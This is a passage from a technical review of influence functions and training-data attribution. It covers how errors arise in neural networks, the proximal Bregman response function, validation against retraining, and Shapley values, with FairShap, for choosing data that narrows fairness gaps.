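Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, divide the group into clusters of points with similar gradients and give each cluster its own weight. They choose the weights by minimising an approximate training objective that includes the curvature of the removed points. This amounts to a Newton step restricted to the clusters' combined directions. In the two-group model, one cluster per group gives the exact Newton step.

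One experiment used a logistic regression that separates dogs from fish and removed random groups containing 30% of the training data. It compared the predicted effects with results from a model that had to stay close to the original one's outputs and parameters, rather than from ordinary retraining. Rescaling a group's whole estimate by one fitted factor improved the median $R^2$, which measures how well the predicted sizes match those results. Using two clusters raised it further, from 0.891 to 0.945. Much of this improvement is in the predicted sizes, since the original scores already ranked the groups accurately. The experiments tested predictions for random groups and didn't use the corrected estimates to choose data.

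They also found that estimates tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more. But even though the ten B positives all have the same score, their summed estimate is twice the true effect.

### A correction that changes the selection

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, leave the estimated parameter shift alone and correct the next step, from the shift to the target. If $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ and $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target $F$, the estimated effect of adding a set $T$ is

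$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla F^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in T}u_i^\top H_F\,u_j.$$

The second sum contains a term for every pair. When the target is a convex validation loss, the term is positive for two records that move the parameters in the same direction, so adding both lowers the loss by less than their scores suggest. In binary logistic regression, similar records with the same label are usually redundant, while adding similar records with different labels lowers the loss by more than their scores suggest. The selection method adds one record at a time and penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen.

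In tests with small neural networks on images of digits and clothing, selecting by first-order scores alone gave worse models than random selection. On the digits, the small selections came from only a few classes. Adding the pairwise term made the classes about as varied as in a random sample and gave a lower test loss than any other method tested.

The researchers then selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Average performance over seven tasks was 66.9 with the pairwise term, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with first-order scores. These models are non-convex, so other errors may also contribute to the differences. On digits, the correction had less room to improve the ranking because the estimates for a group's removal were already well ordered.

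All these targets were losses or likelihoods. When the target is a fairness gap, the pairwise penalty can become a reward. A smooth gap is a difference between two averages, so it isn't convex in general. In the two-group model, the pairwise term makes a second B positive look about 0.009 more helpful than the first, although its actual effect is smaller (0.053 compared with 0.064). For ten B positives, adding the pairwise term increases the predicted rise in B's rate from 0.70 to 1.17, further from the true 0.35. The term accounts for the logistic curve getting steeper as the probability rises from 0.3 towards 0.5, but not for the growing Hessian.

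Squaring the gap gives a target that is smallest when the gap is zero. If we ignore the gap's curvature, the estimate becomes $(F+\text{summed scores})^2$, which penalises overshooting. But it depends only on the sum of the scores, so it is the same for ten near-copies as for ten varied records with the same scores. To tell them apart, we also need the Hessian of the enlarged training set, either through a Newton step for each batch or by refitting and rescoring as records are added.

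## Errors in neural networks

In a neural network, the first-order estimate can be badly wrong even for one record with a tiny weight, because the trained parameters may not be at a minimum or may be at one of many minima. The estimate is inaccurate for a convex model when the change is large, either because it involves many records at once or because one record has high leverage.

### Many minima

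Take a model with a single parameter and the training objective

$$R(\theta) = (\theta^2-1)^2 + 0.005\,\theta.$$

This loss has two valleys, one near −1 with a height of −0.005 and one near +1 with a height of +0.005. Adding a record with the loss $L(\theta)=\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ to 100 training records gives it a weight of $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The record's loss is 2 in the left valley and 0 in the right, so it raises the left valley by 0.02, above the right one. The global minimum therefore jumps from about −1 to about +1.

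At −1, the record's gradient is −2 and the curvature of the objective is 8, so the influence estimate is $0.01\times2/8 = 0.0025$. The actual shift is 800 times as large. As the record's weight $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the minimum drifts to the right until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.005, and then it jumps. The estimate uses the derivative at zero, which describes the drift but not the jump.

Gradient descent settles into a local minimum downhill from its starting point, which may not be the global minimum. If we continue training from −1 with the new record, the parameter moves by the predicted 0.0025. If we start again from +0.5, it ends near +1 with or without the record. Comparing that model with the old one would suggest that the record had an effect of about 2, when the difference actually comes from the starting point.

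Using the same starting point for both runs removes nearly all of this error, because the record changes which valley a run ends in only if the run starts within about 0.001 of zero. If the starting point is random between −2 and 2, about one run in 1,600 still changes valley and moves by 2, which adds 0.00125 to the average effect. The slow drift in the half of the runs that end on the left adds another 0.00125. Averaging influence scores over many runs would give half the true average, because the scores include the drift but not the jumps.

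### Zero and negative curvature

Networks with more parameters than records tend to have directions along which the training loss hardly changes. These are a particular problem when scoring new data. Suppose a candidate record has an occupation code that no training record has. The coefficient for that code has no effect on the training loss, so its curvature is zero. If the candidate has a positive label and a predicted probability of 0.3, its gradient along that coefficient is −0.7. With 1,000 training records, the estimated shift in the coefficient is 0.7 with damping of 0.001 and 0.07 with damping of 0.01.

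A candidate with the same gradient along a direction of curvature 0.1 gets an estimated shift of about 0.007 with either amount of damping. The damping therefore determines how much the unusual candidate's estimated shift differs from the ordinary one's. This can't happen when we remove a training point from a logistic regression, because a training point's gradient has no component along a flat direction.

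Negative curvature is worse, because dividing by a negative number reverses the direction of the estimated shift. Suppose the curvature is −0.02 and the record's gradient is −1. The derivative should be positive, but the formula gives −50. Damping of 0.01 raises the curvature to −0.01, which doubles the wrong-signed derivative to −100. Damping of 0.03 makes the derivative +100, which at least has the right sign.

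Networks rarely reach a true minimum, where the loss has no directions of negative curvature. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), training typically leaves modern networks at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary, where the original formula is undefined. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

### Early stopping, random runs and inexact solves

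If training stops early, adding a record and then training to convergence combines the record's effect with the effect of the extra training. In the two-group model, suppose that training starts with every probability at 0.5 and stops when group B's has fallen to 0.4, on its way to 0.3. We then add a B positive and train to convergence, which gives B a probability of 4/11, or 0.364. The record raised the probability by 0.064, because full training without it would have ended at 0.3. But the probability is 0.036 lower than when training stopped, which makes the record appear to harm B. The influence estimate at the stopped parameters is +0.06, which is close to the record's own effect but opposite in sign to the change a user would see.

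Random starting parameters and random data order add noise to the fairness gap. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs and one record changes the gap by 0.0002, we would need 80,000 runs with the record and 80,000 without to estimate its effect with a standard error half its size. For a batch of 100 such records with a combined effect of 0.02, eight runs with the batch and eight without would be enough.

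Finally, for large networks, the linear system in the influence function has to be solved approximately. Wang and colleagues show that stopping the iterative solver LiSSA after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. For example, stopping after 100 steps of size 0.1 adds damping of about 0.1.

### How far the estimates were from retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the combined effect of these problems. They estimated each training point's influence on the loss at one test point. They then removed points one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the ordering by estimated influence with the ordering by actual change in loss.

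"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first tests Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, on a network with one hidden layer of five units. The network is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so solving for influence adds no approximation error. For the test point with the highest loss, the paper compares estimated influence with the change in loss after retraining, using the top sixth of the training points. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Curvature rose with depth, which may explain part of the decline.

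They then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are the rank correlations for the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on the highest-loss test image:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
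| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Estimates for the deepest network, ResNet-50, were poor on both datasets. Weight decay always improved the estimates on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for VGG13 and ResNet-18 were better without it.

The correlation also depended on which test and training images the researchers used. For the small convolutional network with weight decay, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It fell sharply when they used training images around the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the most influential ones. This drop matters less to someone who needs only the top of the ranking than to someone who needs the whole order.

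On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the retraining was unreliable. Two more passes through the full training set lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing a single image, so we can't judge the estimates from this result. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

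### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation, although curvature still rose with network size. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. Regularisation improved the correlation.

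This conclusion is weaker because, unlike in the original experiment, they computed influence on the last layer only and retrained only that layer after removing a point. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression, and its training objective is convex however wide or deep the rest of the network is, so it isn't surprising that size mattered less. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that the correlation fell sharply in larger networks.

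The objection to retraining from the trained parameters is stronger. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its original valley of the loss surface. In that case, the measured effect includes the effect of moving to a new valley, and a low correlation could be due to a flawed measurement.

They also criticise rank correlation, citing two experiments that both scored about 0.85. In one, the predicted effects matched the actual ones apart from scale, and in the other the two differed a lot. This is a good reason not to use rank correlation as evidence about the sizes of effects, but it's a weaker objection when the goal is a ranking.

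### The proximal Bregman response function

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* splits the difference between the influence estimate and the result of retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from the original random parameters and continuing from the trained ones can end at different minima.
- **Proximity gap:** damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
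- **Non-convergence gap:** extra training changes an unfinished model even if the data stay the same.
- **Linearisation error:** the estimate replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** the inverse-Hessian calculation is inexact.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" (Bae et al., 2022) divides the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts: starting from the trained weights instead of from scratch, penalising movement away from those weights, stopping training before it converges, linearisation error and solver error. The paper tested networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, removing 20 random training points one at a time. It measured each part by how much it changed the outputs on the training data. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference. In most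 of the networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

This means that the estimate is a fairly good approximation of something other than retraining. The paper calls it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters when training stopped, converged or not, and let $f(\theta,x)$ be the network's output. For a record $z$ added with weight $\varepsilon$, the PBRF is

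$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The paper writes it for removal, with a minus sign before $\varepsilon$. The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output $u$ is from the old output $u^s$ on training point $i$. If $\ell_i(u)$ is the loss on that point as a function of the output, then

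$$D_i(u,u^s) = \ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla\ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s).$$

This is the gap between the loss and its tangent at the old output. It is zero when the output hasn't changed, so $\theta^s$ is the exact minimum when $\varepsilon=0$, even if training stopped early. For the usual classification loss, minimising the first term is equivalent to training on the same records with each label replaced by the model's own predicted probability.

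In the early-stopped two-group model, group B's probability is 0.4, so the PBRF gives each of B's ten members a label of 0.4. If we ignore damping, adding a positive example raises the probability to $(10\times0.4+1)/11 = 0.455$, a rise of 0.055, compared with the influence estimate of 0.06. The PBRF leaves out the further training that would have moved B's probability towards 0.3.

The derivative of the PBRF at $\varepsilon=0$ is exactly the influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which Grosse and colleagues also use for language models. The paper compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of retraining on a tenth of MNIST. These are the rank correlations:

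| Network | Retrained from original start | Continued from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so the first column is indistinguishable from zero.

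Briefly fine-tuning an existing model on added records, while keeping its other predictions steady, is close to what the PBRF describes, so the scores should be useful for that. The first column applies to someone who trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. The scores may still have some value there, because removing a single random image has so small an effect that noise could hide it, and removing a batch would have a larger effect. But a good match with the PBRF is not evidence that the scores match the effect of retraining. The paper argues that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact effect of retraining. That argument is weaker for buying data to make the next model fairer.

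More damping makes the mismatch with retraining less visible. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* reports that more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors in its experiments but widened the proximity gap. The influence estimate then matches the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) better, while the PBRF moves further from the result of retraining.

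### Influence on a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one random draw from the distribution of models that the same procedure could produce. It defines a training point's effect as a change in that distribution. The paper argues that leave-one-out is therefore "not broken, just noisy", because a method can predict the change in the distribution well and still fail to predict the difference between any one pair of runs.

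They also derive the influence formula without assuming convexity. The derivation differentiates through the training run itself, a method called unrolled differentiation. Suppose that each step uses all the data with learning rate $\eta$, and let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to the weight of $z$. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,r_t - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

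If training settles at a minimum, $r$ stops changing when $Hr = -\nabla L(z)$, which gives the familiar $r = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The proof covers random batches and a learning rate that shrinks over time. It applies to any minimum the run reaches, even if it isn't unique.

In the recursion, $r$ grows without limit near a saddle point, because the factor $1-\eta H$ is above 1 in directions of negative curvature. Along a flat direction the factor is exactly 1, so $r$ keeps what it accumulated earlier in training, and it continues to grow if $\nabla L(z)$ has a component along that direction. The theorem therefore assumes that $\nabla L(z)$ has no such component. The candidate with the new occupation code violates this assumption, so the theorem gives less support for scoring a candidate pool than for scoring training points.

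The recursion follows one run at a time, so it also leaves out the rare runs in which a record moves training to a different region of low loss. A second theorem describes the final parameters by a probability distribution concentrated on the global minima of the training loss, and shows that the influence formula is the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one. But the theorem assumes that the reweighted record has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes cases where one minimum fits the record better than another.

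On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the influence estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from unrolled differentiation late in training. This confirms the theorem in one case, but both sets of values are estimates. In a separate demonstration on the same data, the distribution predicted after removing a group of points was closer to that of the retrained models than the original distribution was.

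The distributional view also captures effects that barely change the average. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely shifted it but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Similarly, a record could make the fairness gap in any one trained model much less predictable without changing the average gap, and a ranking by average effect would put that record near the middle.

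*MAGIC* (2025) computes the exact derivative through a specific training run, so it doesn't need to assume that training has converged. Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their tests because they scale poorly to many queries, but this is less serious here because a fairness gap is a single query. The derivative still applies to only one run and does not predict jumps between valleys of the loss landscape.

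### Better solves and averaging over models

The choice of solver seems to matter more in some networks than in others. On the Iris dataset, Basu and colleagues found that the exact Hessian gave only slightly better rankings than a stochastic approximation. In larger networks, Wang and colleagues got much better results by refining EK-FAC.

A more stable test than removing single points used 100 random halves of the training data. Models were retrained on each half with several random seeds, and the results were averaged. The test then compared the ordering of the halves with the ordering predicted by summing the influence scores. For GPT-2, a small language model, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models. The rank correlation was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6.

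These figures are much higher than the near-zero correlations for single removals from a random start, most likely because swapping half the data has a large effect and averaging over seeds removes much of the noise. This fits the argument that leave-one-out is noisy. The test is also easier, because each prediction adds up thousands of scores and errors in individual scores can cancel. A correlation of 0.6 on random halves therefore doesn't show that the top 100 records are the right ones.

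Averaging over several models helped more when the solve was accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that better solves reduce the error within each model, while averaging reduces the error from assuming a single minimum. Averaging requires training several models before scoring any data, but this still takes much less compute than retraining for each candidate.

### When the validation loss is sharp

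Even if the new parameters are estimated perfectly, a linear estimate of the change in validation loss can have the wrong sign. Suppose the loss has a slope of −0.1 and a curvature of 100 along the direction of the shift, and the parameters move by 0.01. The linear estimate is a fall of 0.001. The curvature adds $\frac12\times100\times0.01^2 = 0.005$, so the loss rises by 0.004, and the linear estimate makes a harmful record look helpful.

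Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, argue that this is the main source of error when the training labels are noisy. They prove an upper bound on the share of records whose score has the wrong sign:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\mu^2}{R^2}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the highest validation loss within reach of the estimated parameter changes, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the average size of the scores among truly helpful and truly harmful records. If $R=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the bound is 0.98, which is useless as a guarantee. The bound does tighten when the validation loss is lower and flatter, which is sensible.

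One method first tunes the model on the validation set to find a flat minimum, then scores each training point with a quadratic formula. A test on CIFAR-10 photographs with real labelling mistakes measured the probability that a mislabelled image ranks as more harmful than a correctly labelled one. On the noisiest labels, this probability was 66% with the standard LiSSA scores and 96% with the new scores, compared with 50% for guessing.

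The improvement is large, but it doesn't carry over directly to fairness. The new scores are always positive, so they can't distinguish records that narrow a gap from those that widen it. The method relies on the model being at a minimum of the validation loss, while a signed fairness gap has no minimum at zero. Detecting wrong labels is also a different task from predicting the effect of retraining.

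### Language models trained with and without the target data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring training examples contain the material that a language model learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same data minus every sentence containing the pattern. They tested facts similarly, by removing sentences that mention both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

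The researchers kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. In the largest model, for example, filtering out words such as "anymore" and "ever" in negative sentences cut accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%. They then scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test item minus its influence on an incorrect version, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern.

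Up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the tested pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", compared with at best 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. K-FAC did best on grammar, and the plain gradient dot product was the weakest method overall.

Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the scores are wrong. For reflexives, "the boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself". But BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no information from the model, found the right sentences for reflexives every time and matched the best influence method on one other pattern. An influence ranking should be compared with a simple method like this before anyone commits to the extra computation.

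The design improves on earlier tests because training the second model confirmed that the filtered set as a whole mattered. But nobody removed the top ten sentences and retrained, so the experiment tests whether the scores find relevant data, not whether they predict the effect of removing it. The experiment also used only one random seed per model.

### No test of a fairness gap

Basu et al. and Epifano et al. measured only changes in loss. The PBRF experiments measured losses and outputs, Wang et al. measured prediction errors and margins, and Ye et al. and Sindlinger et al. checked whether influence scores found particular kinds of data. None of these studies measured a fairness gap, but Gopher's tests did, and its estimates for a neural network on the Adult dataset greatly understated the effect of retraining.

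The nearest evidence for adding data and for targets other than loss comes from networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) adapts the PBRF to predict the effect of adding or deleting a link on validation loss and on two measures of how information spreads through the graph. The predictions had correlations of up to 0.95 with the actual changes. An older method's correlations were only 0.09 and 0.14 on the two information measures.

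That comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the paper checks the new method against the PBRF and the older one against ordinary retraining from the original starting point. The high correlations therefore show that the formula can handle additions and unusual targets, but not that it predicts retraining. In a separate test, models were trained on the edited graphs. Choosing links by validation loss raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points on three datasets, which is modest evidence that the ranking is useful.

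Averaging over a few test points evidently doesn't fix a poor influence estimate, so a fairness gap may not be easier to predict than the loss on one test point, even though it averages over many people. When Basu and colleagues tried eight test points together, the rank correlation was 0.78 for the small convolutional network but only 0.11 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs.

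In the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the network's outputs hardly depended on the flat directions, so errors there did little harm. Effects on a fairness gap may be harder to estimate, because the gap compares groups and one of them may be rare in the training data. The parameters that matter most for that group could then be the ones with the least curvature, where the estimate depends most on the damping. Recomputing the ranking with ten times the damping takes one more solve, and a large change in the order would be a sign of this problem.

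## Checking a ranking against retraining and Shapley values

A ranking can be wrong even if it barely changes when the damping changes. To check it, we have to change the model or its training data and compare the result with the prediction.

### What to compare a ranking with

The test that needs the least compute takes one step of gradient descent on a candidate and measures how the fairness gap changes. It catches sign errors and faulty gradients but, like the single-update check by Wang, Wang and Liu, is weak evidence about full retraining. *LoRIF* uses a version called tail-patch for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are too large to retrain repeatedly. Tail-patch trains the model for one step on the highest-ranked examples and measures whether the target text becomes more probable. On GPT-2 small, gradient-based methods that did better on tail-patch also predicted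 the effects of retraining better. Tail-patch can therefore help with choosing a method, but this result doesn't mean that each record's one-step effect matches its retraining effect.

A more demanding test continues training from the current parameters. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes it for people who have a finished model but can't retrain it from scratch. They train the model further on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without one record, then subtract one result from the other. Both runs include the extra training, so its effect cancels. In the early-stopped two-group model, group B appears to fall by 0.036, but after this correction the added record's own effect is a rise of 0.064.

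Wei and colleagues averaged these differences over random data orders and compared the averages with scores from eight methods on tabular, image and text data. Scores based only on gradients sometimes matched the averages well after a little further training, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions matched more steadily, but never as closely as the gradient-only scores at their best. The gradient dot product may therefore be the better choice for a brief update to an existing model.

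Someone who will train a new model on the enlarged dataset needs to compare the ranking with retraining from scratch. A penalised logistic regression has a single minimum, so retraining it once to convergence gives the exact effect of a change to the data. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, supplies 5,000 logistic regressions, each trained with one handwritten digit left out, and 5,000 small neural networks. Developers can use these models to test scoring code on model outputs before applying the code to a fairness gap.

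For a neural network, retraining once per record isn't enough, because random variation between runs can hide the effect of a single record, as it may have done in Basu and colleagues' ImageNet test. *LoRIF* reduces this noise by pairing runs. It removed 50 randomly chosen passages, one at a time, from the 1,024 used to train GPT-2 small. For each of 50 random seeds, the runs with and without a passage had the same starting parameters and data order. After averaging over the seeds, the rank correlation between the measured effects and the influence scores was about 0.40. The test took 2,550 training runs.

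### How noise lowers a measured correlation

The standard test for large models is to retrain on random subsets of the data, as in the GPT-2 test on random halves. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the summed scores for each subset and the average results of retraining on it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that this correlation drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one record.

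Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how much retraining noise lowers an ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of seeds per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the true effects between subsets. They estimated a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. On the image classifier, perfect scores would have a correlation of 0.48 using one seed per subset, 0.77 using five and 0.92 using twenty.

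If the fairness gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs and single-record effects vary by about 0.0002, $\lambda$ is 10,000, and perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.10 even with 100 seeds. If batch effects vary by about 0.02, $\lambda$ is 1, and two seeds are enough for a correlation of 0.82.

Another option is to estimate the noise and remove it. Vary and colleagues measure the variance between seeds on the same subset, subtract its share from the variance of the averaged outputs, and recompute the correlation. This works with as few as two seeds per subset, so a fixed number of training runs is better used on more subsets than on many seeds for each.

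All of these averages measure the mean effect, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose also scoring predictions of other changes, such as a change in the variance between runs. For fairness, that means also reporting how much the gap varies between seeds.

### A check on the candidate pool

The following check is affordable for most small models:

1. Split the held-out data into a scoring set and a test set, with the same mix of groups and outcomes in each. Compute all the scores on the scoring set.
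2. Draw 20 candidates at random from the top tenth of the ranking, 20 from the middle tenth and 20 from the bottom tenth. If their labels are missing, obtain them.
3. Retrain once without any addition and once with each candidate. For a neural network, replace each candidate with a batch from the same part of the ranking, and use at least two seeds, pairing the runs with and without the batch.
4. Measure the change in the smooth gap, the gap in decisions and accuracy on the test set.
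5. Report the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, the share with the right sign, and the average change in gap and accuracy for each part of the ranking.

That takes 61 trainings, or about an hour for a model that trains in a minute. An exact ranking of 10,000 candidates would take a week.

The rank correlation needs careful interpretation because the sample leaves out most of the ranking. If the scores put every candidate in the right third of the sample but order each third at random, the correlation is still about 0.89. A separate correlation for each third is therefore worth reporting as well, although with 20 candidates per third its standard error is about 0.23. Sign agreement also needs a baseline, because if 80% of the sampled candidates narrow the gap, predicting that they all do is right 80% of the time.

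Two rankings can flag similar numbers of harmful points but disagree about which points are harmful. In COMPAS, unlike Adult, Bhatt and colleagues found nearly as many unfairness-increasing points with influence scores (598) as with exact leave-one-out (614). But 519 of the influence-score points were correctly classified, compared with 325 of the leave-one-out points, so at least 194 of the 598 were missing from the leave-one-out list.

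The average change in the gap matters most to a buyer. The top candidates should narrow the gap more than the middle ones, and more than candidates chosen by a simple rule, such as taking positive examples from the disfavoured group. If they don't beat the simple rule, the buyer gains nothing by using the scores.

Batches should be the same size, because changing the amount of data can also change the amount of training. In another *LoRIF* experiment, removing the top-ranked 1% of passages made GPT-2 small worse at predicting ten validation passages, while removing the bottom 1% made it better. A good ranking should produce this pattern, but the number of passes through the data was fixed, so the models trained on less data also took fewer steps. Removing a random batch of the same size would separate the effect of which passages were removed from the effect of taking fewer steps.

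An independent check is especially important when the people supplying the influence scores have a stake in them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains the model can manipulate these scores, including those used for fairness reweighting.

### When the validation set has few people from one group

Even with exact retraining, a ranking can be wrong because the validation set is too small. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, computed their scores on 15% of the German credit data. The full dataset has 1,000 people, of whom 110 are under 25 with good credit and 590 are older with good credit. The scoring set therefore has about 16 creditworthy young people and 88 creditworthy older ones. If the model approves 80% of each group, the standard error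 of the equal opportunity gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{16}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{88}} = 0.109.$$

A 95% interval is then about ±0.21. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 16 young people, so adding more older people would hardly reduce it. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take at least 180 creditworthy young people, more than the whole dataset contains.

If the true gap is 0.05, the measured gap has the wrong sign about a third of the time, and the wrong sign reverses a ranking by effect on the absolute gap.

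Two candidates can also be ranked in the wrong order even when the sign of the gap is right. Suppose that candidate C raises creditworthy young people's probabilities by an average of 0.0002 more than candidate D does, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.001 across people. With 16 people, the standard error of the average difference is $0.001/\sqrt{16} = 0.00025$, so D ranks above C about 21% of the time. With 400 people, D almost never ranks above C.

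We can measure this instability by resampling the validation set with replacement and recomputing the ranking for each sample. Each repeat requires solving for $s$ once more but no retraining. If a record ranks near the top in some repeats and near the bottom in others, the data can't support a claim about its value.

### Shapley values

An influence score measures a point's effect at the present training set. A Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the point's effect over every subset of the other training points. If $v(S)$ is the result of training on subset $S$, such as the model's accuracy or fairness gap, point $i$ has the value

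$$\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The Shapley formula averages the effects within each subset size and then averages over the sizes. For a dataset of 10,000 records, subsets with fewer than 1,000 records therefore get a tenth of the total weight, even if nobody intends to train on so little data.

Four properties define Shapley values. The values of all the points add up to the value of the full dataset, points with identical effects get equal values, and a point that never changes anything gets zero. If a quantity is the sum of two others, each point's Shapley value for that quantity is the sum of its Shapley values for the other two.

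Leave-one-out retraining and Shapley values can disagree when training records are duplicated. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a record, and either copy is enough to narrow the gap by 0.04. Removing one copy leaves the gap unchanged, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. Its Shapley value is 0.02, the average of its effect when added before the other copy (0.04) and after it (zero). A third record that always narrows the gap by 0.01 ranks above the copies by leave-one-out effect and below them by Shapley value.

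In a smooth model, a record's influence shrinks as copies of it are added, but does not reach zero. Adding four identical B positives to the two-group model's training data narrows the gap by 0.064, 0.053, 0.045 and 0.038 in turn. With the original 20 records always included, each copy's Shapley value is the average of these effects, 0.050. After all four are added, the influence estimate for adding a fifth is 0.036, and the actual effect is 0.033. Influence is therefore the better guide to which data to buy next, while Shapley values are better suited to sharing credit among data suppliers.

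Computing exact Shapley values usually takes a separate training run for every subset of the training records, which is about a million runs for 20 records and more than $10^{30}$ for 100.

### How FairShap gets exact values

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's method, FairShap, avoids these runs by using a nearest-neighbour model. This model predicts a person's label from the $K$ most similar training records, so adding a record matters only when it is among the closest. For each person $j$ in the validation set, which the paper calls the reference set, FairShap sorts the $n$ training records from nearest to furthest. It then works inwards from the furthest:

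$$\Phi_{n,j}=\frac{\mathbb 1[y_n=y_j]}{n}, \qquad \Phi_{i,j}=\Phi_{i+1,j}+\frac{\mathbb 1[y_i=y_j]-\mathbb 1[y_{i+1}=y_j]}{\max(K,i)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. $\Phi_{i,j}$ is record $i$'s exact Shapley value for the probability of classifying person $j$ correctly.

For example, take $K=1$ and three training records. The nearest and furthest have the same label as person $j$, and the middle one doesn't. The furthest gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, as they should, because the nearest record gives the right prediction.

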